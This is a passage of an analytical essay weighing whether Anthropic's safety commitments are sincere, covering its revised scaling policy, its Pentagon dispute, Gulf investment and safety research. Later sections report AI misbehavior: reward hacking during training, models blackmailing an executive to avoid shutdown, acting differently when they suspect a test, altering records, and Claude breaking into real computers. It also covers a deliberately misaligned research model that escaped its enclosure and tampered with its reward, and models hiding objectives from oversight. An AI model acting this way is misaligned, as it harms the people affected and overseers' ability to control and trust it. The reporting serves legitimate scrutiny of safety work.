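Karnofsky's hopes for the new policy rest mainly on the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress openly. It aims to have AI examine records of all its critical development work for signs of sabotage or theft by January 2027, and to make a broad set of security improvements by July 2027.

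The record so far is mixed. Anthropic launched its experimental security projects in April 2026, then moved the target for their first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. It also finished a study of data retention and decided not to set a follow-up goal. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to match or exceed what outside participants in its bug bounty program could find.

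The delay had a sensible reason, but Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, months before the July target for its main security improvements. Under the earlier policy, if a model reached such a threshold before the required security was ready, Anthropic would have had to wait, whereas now it can report the gap and continue.

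Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. If it justifies a risky decision by pointing out that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must report the decision, get the report approved by the board and the trustees, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a chain of claims about whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims, along with limitations such as the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Outsiders can dispute such claims, which they could not do with a bare statement that a model had not crossed a threshold.

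### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the old policy had spurred better safeguards and encouraged rivals to adopt similar frameworks, but had failed in other ways. It said that tests had left a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous, and that governments had turned toward competitiveness. It added that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The announcement cites the research organization RAND, which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible."

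According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years their models had a reasonable chance of reaching thresholds that would require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have made things worse. Some rivals would have welcomed it as an opportunity. Because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, the public would have thought the company deluded and taken later warnings less seriously. An Anthropic executive told Time, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

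Karnofsky's best argument is that the RSP could make it harder for people at Anthropic to be honest about risk. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a ruinous pause, and that prospect could lead the company to look less hard for danger. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be ready. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

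Giving the decision to outside testers with no stake in the answer could have relieved the same pressure without removing the penalty. Karnofsky replies that outside review was untested and suitable reviewers were hard to find. Anthropic therefore required it only for highly capable models whose public reports were heavily redacted, and began trial reviews in the meantime.

### What critics say Anthropic broke

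Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. He thinks people should judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the revision "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions." Someone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pause commitment has a complaint even if the new policy is better, because the company benefited from their trust and then changed the policy.

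Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never believed in the policy and that events had proved him right to call it empty. Anthropic built the classifiers partly to comply with the policy, which counts against that view. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic focused the policy from the beginning too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots, which people have used to commit fraud and create malware. She called the February revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business."

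Another critic cites the RSP revisions, the assurance about the frontier, Anthropic's lobbying and its severance agreements to argue more broadly that its leaders cannot be trusted. He says staff should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier company and decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. His case is strongest where readers can compare documents, as with the promises that disappeared in 2024, and weaker where it depends on anonymous sources, such as the people who told him that the policy's wording had little influence on the leaders' decisions.

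He also points to Anthropic's promise, in its 2023 essay, to act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would be unable to control the technology. The two statements are compatible, because people can take precautions against something they don't expect. But outsiders need to know what evidence would change Amodei's mind. Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, but has kept that document private.

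### Learning or competitive pressure

If Anthropic revised its policy because it was learning, the changes should follow new information, tighten rules as well as loosen them, and come with a public explanation. If it was yielding to competition, it should have loosened the most burdensome rules shortly before they would have applied, and had reasons to say little about it.

Anthropic has tightened some rules and loosened others. Most of the stricter rules require it to write, publish or review something. The loosened rules govern when it must stop and how well it must protect its models, requirements that can be far more demanding. Its silence about the promises it dropped in 2024 also suggests pressure, or at least carelessness, while its long public defense of version 3.0 fits better with a company that had learned something.

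The timing of the February revision does little to show whether Anthropic was escaping a rule just before it applied or had honestly learned that the rule was unworkable. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold for automating AI research. People often discover that a rule is unworkable when they first try to prepare for it, so either explanation fits this timing. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

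Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the revision appeared on the same day as a report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of its model. Work on version 3.0 began long before the ultimatum, and Anthropic refused the demand, which makes it less likely that the ultimatum prompted the revision.

Only some of the reasons Anthropic gave were new. It had learned that its tests could not show clearly when a model became dangerous. But it already knew in 2023 that rivals might race ahead, since METR had proposed an exception for that case. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

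Because the tests were ambiguous, Anthropic had good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it did not have to give up its promise to pause. It could have dropped the fixed levels and promised to stop whenever it could not make a strong argument for safety. Version 3.0 includes almost exactly that rule as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic therefore changed the form of the rule because of what it had learned, but declined to bind itself alone because of competition.

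This supports the view that competition has displaced some of the company's original purpose, though it does not show that the leaders stopped caring about safety. If Karnofsky is right that a lone pause would have backfired, a sincere company should have dropped the promise. It should also have been more careful about making the promise in 2023, since the reason for abandoning it was foreseeable and the company gained trust and recruits from it.

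Anthropic can still delay a release without a rule requiring it to. On November 30, 2026, it announced a six-week delay of its next frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the announcement did not test what Anthropic would do if its investors objected.

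## When safety helps sales and when it costs them

In February 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial criticizing OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads. The promise may protect users, since a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to make its chatbot steer conversations toward their products. It also cost Anthropic little, because most of its income comes from businesses, and it gave the company a selling point, so viewers could not tell from the commercial which of these reasons had mattered.

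The same problem affects any act that serves both safety and profit. Suppose a company takes a step whenever *P* + *wS* is greater than zero, where *P* is the profit from the step, *S* is how much safer it makes the world, and *w* is the dollar value the company places on each unit of safety. If a step increases both profit and safety, even a company that places no value on safety will take it, so outsiders learn nothing about *w*. They learn about *w* only when profit and safety conflict. A company that gives up $100 million to gain 2 units of safety must value each unit at $50 million or more. One that accepts $100 million for a step that reduces safety by 2 units must value each at $50 million or less.

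Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy makes its motives harder to judge. The strategy works only if careful companies do well commercially, because otherwise rivals have no reason to copy them. The better it works, the less people can infer from Anthropic's care about what its leaders value. Someone who only wants AI to be safe should be pleased if the strategy succeeds, but would still want to know what the company does when safety reduces its revenue.

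### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and the models that large businesses wanted to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability." A bank that lets Claude handle its records will lose money if the model invents figures or follows instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email. Training a model to do what its users intend is alignment research, and it also makes the model more reliable for the bank.

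Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes. Suppose that safeguards against biological weapons prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. That is $1.25 per person a year, or about $12,500 for a customer with 10,000 employees. The customer would gain the same amount if it bought its AI elsewhere and other companies paid for the safeguards. Meanwhile, its programmers have to put up with the safeguards' false alarms. Anthropic's sales are therefore good evidence that reliability is profitable, but they provide little evidence about whether the company would protect the public from rare disasters if nobody rewarded it for doing so.

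Safety also helps Anthropic hire. Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery that the company offers researchers the chance to create a "machine god" while seeing themselves as people who care about the danger and are smart enough to manage it. He thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because it was divided over whether it was a research lab or a consumer company, and lost a lot of talent to Anthropic.

### Ben Thompson's argument

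In June 2026, while the government's order was keeping Fable off the market, Thompson wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models that others, mainly in China, soon imitated and gave away. He argued that if models become interchangeable, the profit goes to whoever deals directly with the user, so the labs have to replace software companies rather than just supply them.

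To do that they need better models, which need data from real use. Thompson thinks this is a major reason the labs sell subscriptions so cheaply. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 Claude plan buys usage worth $8,000. A lab that handles more of a customer's work gets more data, which improves its models and wins it more work.

In his third step, Thompson infers that Anthropic thinks it should have the final say over AI in general. He bases this on Fable's hidden limits and on the company's insistence, in the Pentagon dispute, on a say in how others use Claude. Since Anthropic's leaders also expect AI to do all economic work, he concludes that they effectively want "power over everything and everyone."

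Anthropic gives safety as its reason in each case, and Thompson thinks it is sincere. Its leaders believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously, so decisions that look cynical or naive to outsiders seem necessary to them. Thompson calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every such decision also suits the business. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. But people can do without a phone, and he fears a company that is just as confident in its own judgment while building something powerful enough to rival a state. He argues that people convinced of their good intentions can justify doing great harm.

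Thompson is probably right that conviction removes some restraints. Cynics may drop a safety argument once it starts losing them money, and their employees may resist or leak. If everyone believes in the purpose, nobody inside the company has a reason to object. But believers also turn down profitable opportunities they think are dangerous, and evidence about the danger can change their minds. Conviction makes a company's behavior more extreme in both directions, so how dangerous conviction is depends on whether the beliefs are right.

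Thompson's argument that the hidden limits show a desire for universal power is weaker. A company can want to slow its rivals' research without wanting to govern everyone, and Amodei has since proposed a law that would let the government block risky training, including Anthropic's own. Thompson's claim that Anthropic's safety reasons always suit its business is more useful because people can check it. If he is right, Anthropic will rarely, if ever, adopt a safety measure that loses it customers.

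### Keeping Fable users' data for 30 days

When Anthropic released Fable, it said it would keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers whose records it had previously promised not to keep. According to Thompson, Anthropic said it needed the records to prevent people from bypassing Fable's safeguards and would not train models on them. He noted that Anthropic had offered no guarantee of this, such as storing the data with an outside company. He expected that if customers accepted the rule, Anthropic would eventually train on the data, possibly while calling that a safety measure too.

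The safety reason is credible. An attacker can split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking requests, or try hundreds of wordings until one gets through. A system that checks one conversation at a time may miss the pattern, but investigators with several weeks of records have a better chance of finding it. A developer that wanted the data mainly for training would have had reason to ask for a longer period and to make no promise against training on it.

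The rule also seems to have hurt sales, which fits poorly with Thompson's beautiful coincidence. Anthropic discussed the retention problem in its October prospectus, and Mowshowitz listed it among the likely reasons why growth had slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which was slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz also mentioned customers' dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly the summer season, so nobody can say how much of the slowdown the rule caused.

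One could reply that Anthropic was accepting lost sales to keep the option of using the data later. If so, it would probably resist giving up that option. It could do so by promising in its contracts never to train on the records, with penalties for breaking the promise, or by handing them to an outside custodian that would release them only for investigations of misuse. Either step would preserve most of the safety benefit. A company that wanted the records only to investigate misuse would lose little by the first step, though the second might slow its investigations.

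### The pressure to keep growing

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure." He added that the company made things even harder for itself with "all this safety stuff," which he thought it did more of than its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him calling the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible." Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation.

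The admission is partly self-praise, because a company that complains about the burden of its principles is also advertising them. It reveals more about growth. Amodei mentioned survival and keeping up a "10x revenue curve" almost together, though most companies can survive without growing tenfold every year. A frontier lab has less room for slower growth because it must order computing power long before it knows what it will earn. If it orders enough for tenfold growth and revenue only triples, it may be unable to pay. By October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held.

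Amodei's complaint is compatible with the synergies he described to Fortune, because they concern different kinds of safety. Making Claude reliable brings in customers, while delaying a model or blocking many harmless requests drives some away. Each new commitment to buy computing power makes delay more expensive. Anthropic's leaders chose those commitments, so they are partly responsible for the pressure Amodei describes.

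### Recursive self-improvement as a business plan

The prospectus describes a danger that is also part of Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for a future stage in which AI agents build and train their own successors, and warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public.

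Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warns about the same activity. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research." Anthropic says that if those models have harmful aims, they could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in the training of later models, or escape its controls.

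Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." It warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. It acknowledged that people inside the company also worry about existential risk.

These statements describe how safety work could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a model with a hidden harmful aim does much of the research on detecting hidden aims. It could introduce small errors that let its successor pass tests the successor should have failed, and the successor would then design the next tests. Human reviewers could catch some of the errors, but people delegate work to Claude to save time, and careful review would use up some of that time.

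Prospectuses routinely warn about falling behind competitors, so Mowshowitz may be giving one risk factor too much weight. But Anthropic could have told investors that it would use AI for research only as fast as its safety work allowed, whatever competitors did. According to Mowshowitz, the company committed only to letting in outside evaluators and treated the rest of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development as something the whole industry must do together.

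The commercial argument and the argument for staying at the frontier both favor going ahead, so the plan is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. A decision to stop would be much stronger evidence, particularly if rivals kept going and Anthropic's shares fell.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic turned down the Defense Department, a customer that could do it serious harm. Much of the evidence is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between the two. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

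Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

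Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

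Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts reached opposite results, so Anthropic won a major ruling in August but was still in litigation in the fall.

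| What Anthropic challenged | Court | Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Hegseth's bans, and a designation under a 2010 procurement law | Federal district court in San Francisco | August 27, 2026: unlawful retaliation for speech, without due process | The government had already appealed an earlier injunction, and both sides had asked to put that appeal on hold |
| A designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Federal appeals court in Washington | September 25, 2026: upheld, 2 to 1 | On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

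In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The judge found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them. In Washington, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

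The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If both decisions stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the wider bans remain unlawful.

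Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was sincere, but Hegseth had accused it of insincerity. He called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling" and said the company's real aim was "to seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic had used the talks for its public relations.

The emails are better evidence than either side's public statements. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei gave Michael essentially the same reasons he gave in public, and explained them by describing how Claude behaves. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers, which someone seeking a veto would be unlikely to do. The charge about publicity is harder to dismiss. Amodei published a long essay in January that discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the New York Times an interview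 on the subject in February, while the talks continued.

Anthropic was also defending a rule it could not enforce. It could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use by technical means, so the rule depended on the department's willingness to honor a contract. That reduces the safety benefit of the refusal but makes it stronger evidence of what Anthropic values, since a company willing to risk a great deal for a modest improvement in safety must place a high value on safety, on its principles, or on its reputation for having them.

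### What the refusal cost and what it gained

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual rate at which Anthropic was earning revenue that February. The designation threatened much more. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because it was suing over these losses. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about 9 percent of what it earned in the first nine months of the year.

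Hegseth had made the threat two days before Amodei refused, so Amodei knew roughly what was at stake. The billions that Anthropic may have given up with the first Claude became apparent only later. If Amodei thought there was a one-in-three chance that the government would follow through and the courts would allow it, the expected loss was about $1 billion. He may have put the chance lower, since the legal case for the threat was weak and the two sides were still exchanging drafts. Even on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael wrote to him that "we are very close here."

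The losses seem to have been much smaller than Anthropic feared. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried. But the San Francisco court blocked the bans on March 26, less than a month after Trump announced them. By April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might work with the company on Mythos.

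Anthropic also gained goodwill. CNBC reported on February 28 that Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. At $20 a month, a subscriber brings in $240 a year, so about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed for two years would replace the revenue from the Pentagon contract. Replacing $3 billion in a single year would take 12.5 million new subscribers. Public sympathy could plausibly make up for the contract, but hardly for the designation, and Amodei could not have known in advance how much sympathy there would be.

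Sympathy from other engineers may have been worth more. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of major AI companies, including some who work for Anthropic's competitors, supported its case. Anthropic might have lost some of its own staff if it had given in. A company that did not care about safety but depended on people who did might therefore also have refused. This is the most plausible explanation of the decision that does not assume Anthropic was sincere.

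But Anthropic's rivals depend on many of the same people, and they faced a similar choice. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the agreement used other means, including a technical "safety layer," to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff this was "safety theater." If OpenAI was right, Anthropic could have gotten much the same protection at less risk, and its refusal looks more like stubbornness or pride. If Amodei was right, OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic, in a very similar position, had refused at great risk.

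The refusal is probably the best single piece of evidence that Anthropic's principles affect its decisions. If a sincere company in its position would have refused with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.15, an observer who began at even odds should end up 80 percent confident that Anthropic is sincere. These figures are guesses, and someone who thinks fear of losing staff would have forced almost any lab to refuse should raise the second probability. Raising it to 0.4 would reduce the observer's confidence to 60 percent.

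The refusal is more limited evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety from AI itself. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons over their reliability, which resembles ordinary alignment concerns, but it objects to surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds. A company could care deeply about both issues and still build dangerous systems too fast.

Opponents of military AI complain instead that the military used Claude in war anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in strikes on Iran that began hours after Trump's ban. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in one operation in a conversation with a military software vendor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei then assured the department that the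 company did not object. In his public refusal, he stressed that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

This record counts against Anthropic for anyone who expected a safety company to stay out of war, but its leaders had not promised that. They say democracies should use AI to defend themselves. Their objection to autonomous weapons applies only to current models, so it will weaken as Claude becomes more reliable. Anthropic would then have to find another objection or stop objecting, and that choice would be better evidence of its principles than the 2026 refusal was.

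### Chinese-owned customers and Gulf investors

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not offer Claude. American law did not require it to turn away most of these companies. In his statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. A loss of $300 million would be about 6 percent of the roughly $5 billion a year that Anthropic was earning when it announced the rule.

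The sacrifice also had commercial benefits. Chinese developers can train cheaper competitors on a leading model's answers, which is part of the problem Thompson describes, and the rule made that harder. The rule also supported Anthropic's case for tighter controls on selling chips to China. The lost revenue is evidence that Anthropic's leaders take competition with authoritarian states seriously, but an equal sacrifice that left their rivals unaffected would be stronger evidence.

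Anthropic has been less strict about who invests in it. When the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic stake in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic's leaders had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. An investor owned by the government of Abu Dhabi bought about $500 million of the shares. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, though he expected this to enrich dictators. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

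Amodei's reason for taking Gulf money was that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He distinguished this from building large data centers there, which he still thought dangerous because it would put the technology itself within reach of authoritarian governments. He also recognized that investors gain influence when a company hopes they will invest again, and proposed to refuse any conditions they attached. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026.

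The distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder without control cannot direct how Claude behaves. But Amodei privately admitted the conflict with the company's principles and decided that the money mattered more. By the earlier formula, he accepted a profit that set back the purpose somewhat, which puts an upper limit on how much he valued what he gave up. His candor makes deliberate deceit less likely, because he was telling his own employees what critics would say.

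Anthropic still warns about authoritarian power. Nolan reports that in its prospectus the company describes the danger of high-tech surveillance states and says it is committed to working with free societies. Anthropic may have needed the Gulf's money less than Amodei thought. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. But Amodei could not have known in July 2025 that other investors would put in so much, and the computing bills were still to come.

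## Safety research, disclosed failures and outside grades

A company whose purpose is safety should spend more on safety research than its customers would pay for. It should share the results with competitors, because a catastrophe caused by their models would be just as bad, and it should tell the public when its own models misbehave. Anthropic publishes a good deal of research and many embarrassing results about Claude, but it is less open about how much it spends on safety research.

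### What Anthropic spends on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked nine AI companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Anthropic named several teams, including alignment and interpretability, but gave no number. OpenAI gave no number either. Of the five companies that answered the survey, only China's Z.ai gave a figure, "10+."

If Anthropic published the share of its resources that goes to safety research, the figure would be limited evidence. Much alignment work also improves the product, so the company could report a large or small share depending on how it classified that work. Outsiders would also need a way to check the figure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligent AI, but Fortune reported a year later that the team never received it.

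Better evidence comes from work that Anthropic interrupted in early 2026 and described that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model showed signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning rewards in training without doing the assigned task. The model had learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks.

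That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Those engineers equaled 3 percent of the 5,000 employees Anthropic had by November, and were probably a larger share of its staff that spring.

Some of this was ordinary prudence, since customers get less use from a model that games its training, and anyone who stole Mythos would have Anthropic's most valuable asset. But the company was competing hard with OpenAI when it delayed its new features, and no public scandal had yet forced it to act. The episode is modest evidence that Anthropic will move staff off products for the sake of safety, at least for a few months.

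### Research that others have used

Interpretability is the clearest case of Anthropic's research spreading to other labs. In 2023 its researchers used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to split a small model's internal activity into thousands of patterns that people could recognize, such as one for Arabic script. The next year OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a free set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. DeepMind's team later found sparse autoencoders disappointing on practical tasks.

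DeepMind also learned from a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. During Anthropic's checks for misaligned behavior, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found the internal patterns connected with that suspicion and suppressed them to see whether the model would behave worse. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, called the work influential.

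A newer method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A LessWrong post presented an improvement to the method for a model's early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) built on that improvement in *Circuits Updates* and released their code and an online demonstration that uses Qwen, a Chinese model anyone can download.

Sharing this research helps other people make AI safer, but it is fairly weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Methods for reading a model's internal activity do little to make a competitor's product more capable, so Anthropic gives up little advantage by publishing them. Publishing also helps the company recruit researchers.

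In December 2026 the interpretability team announced that it now favors research likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. One reason for the change is that people can learn less from what models write down as they reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its steps. The team also has to investigate a growing number of cases in which Claude misbehaves.

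Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its products already rely on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. In April 2025, Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

The change may reflect commercial pressure, since better monitors help Anthropic release models sooner, but anyone who thinks AI may soon automate AI research should also prefer results in 18 months to results in ten years. DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), so the change is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives in particular. It matters more for whether the company's plan is sound, because Anthropic justified building frontier models partly by the research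 they would allow, and its models have become powerful much faster than its researchers have learned to understand them.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic has disclosed alignment failures in its own models for some time. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 was the company's first to include a detailed misalignment assessment. The best-known result came from a study it released in June 2025.

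The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, they assigned the model a goal, and it then read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. To test whether the model would use the affair to save itself, the researchers deliberately left it few other ways to do so. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

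In a variation, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with about 7 percent when it concluded that it was being tested.

Anthropic traced the blackmail behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and now says it has completely removed the behavior from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But a newer model might pass because it recognizes a famous test. In a follow-up to the study, Anthropic described subtler failures by AI agents, including altering records, hiding a code change, and coaching a person who was acting on the agent's behalf.

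### Attacks on real computers

The blackmail took place in a fictional scenario, but several later cases had real victims. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computers. The outside firm that built the tests had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

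The Decoder reported that Anthropic at first blamed operational errors and argued that the models had reasonably mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. One of the three models had stopped on its own after it identified its target as unrelated to the exercise. By August 31, Anthropic had conceded that the incidents also involved two alignment failures. Claude may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and it recklessly pursued a narrow task.

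Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Staff found it while collecting records to share with METR, an outside research group. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The same assessment weakened Anthropic's original excuse. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company published that transcript for others to study. It also noted that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or pursued anything except the assigned exercise.

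To study one possible cause, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on, or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its enclosure, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it even gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model had done nothing as bad, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

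That result should help every company that trains models this way. It also makes Anthropic look good, since the company concluded that its spring cleanup was a major reason its released models behave better, and noted that the bad model resembled those in other companies' incidents. Outsiders can't easily check how much worse Claude would have been without the cleanup.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

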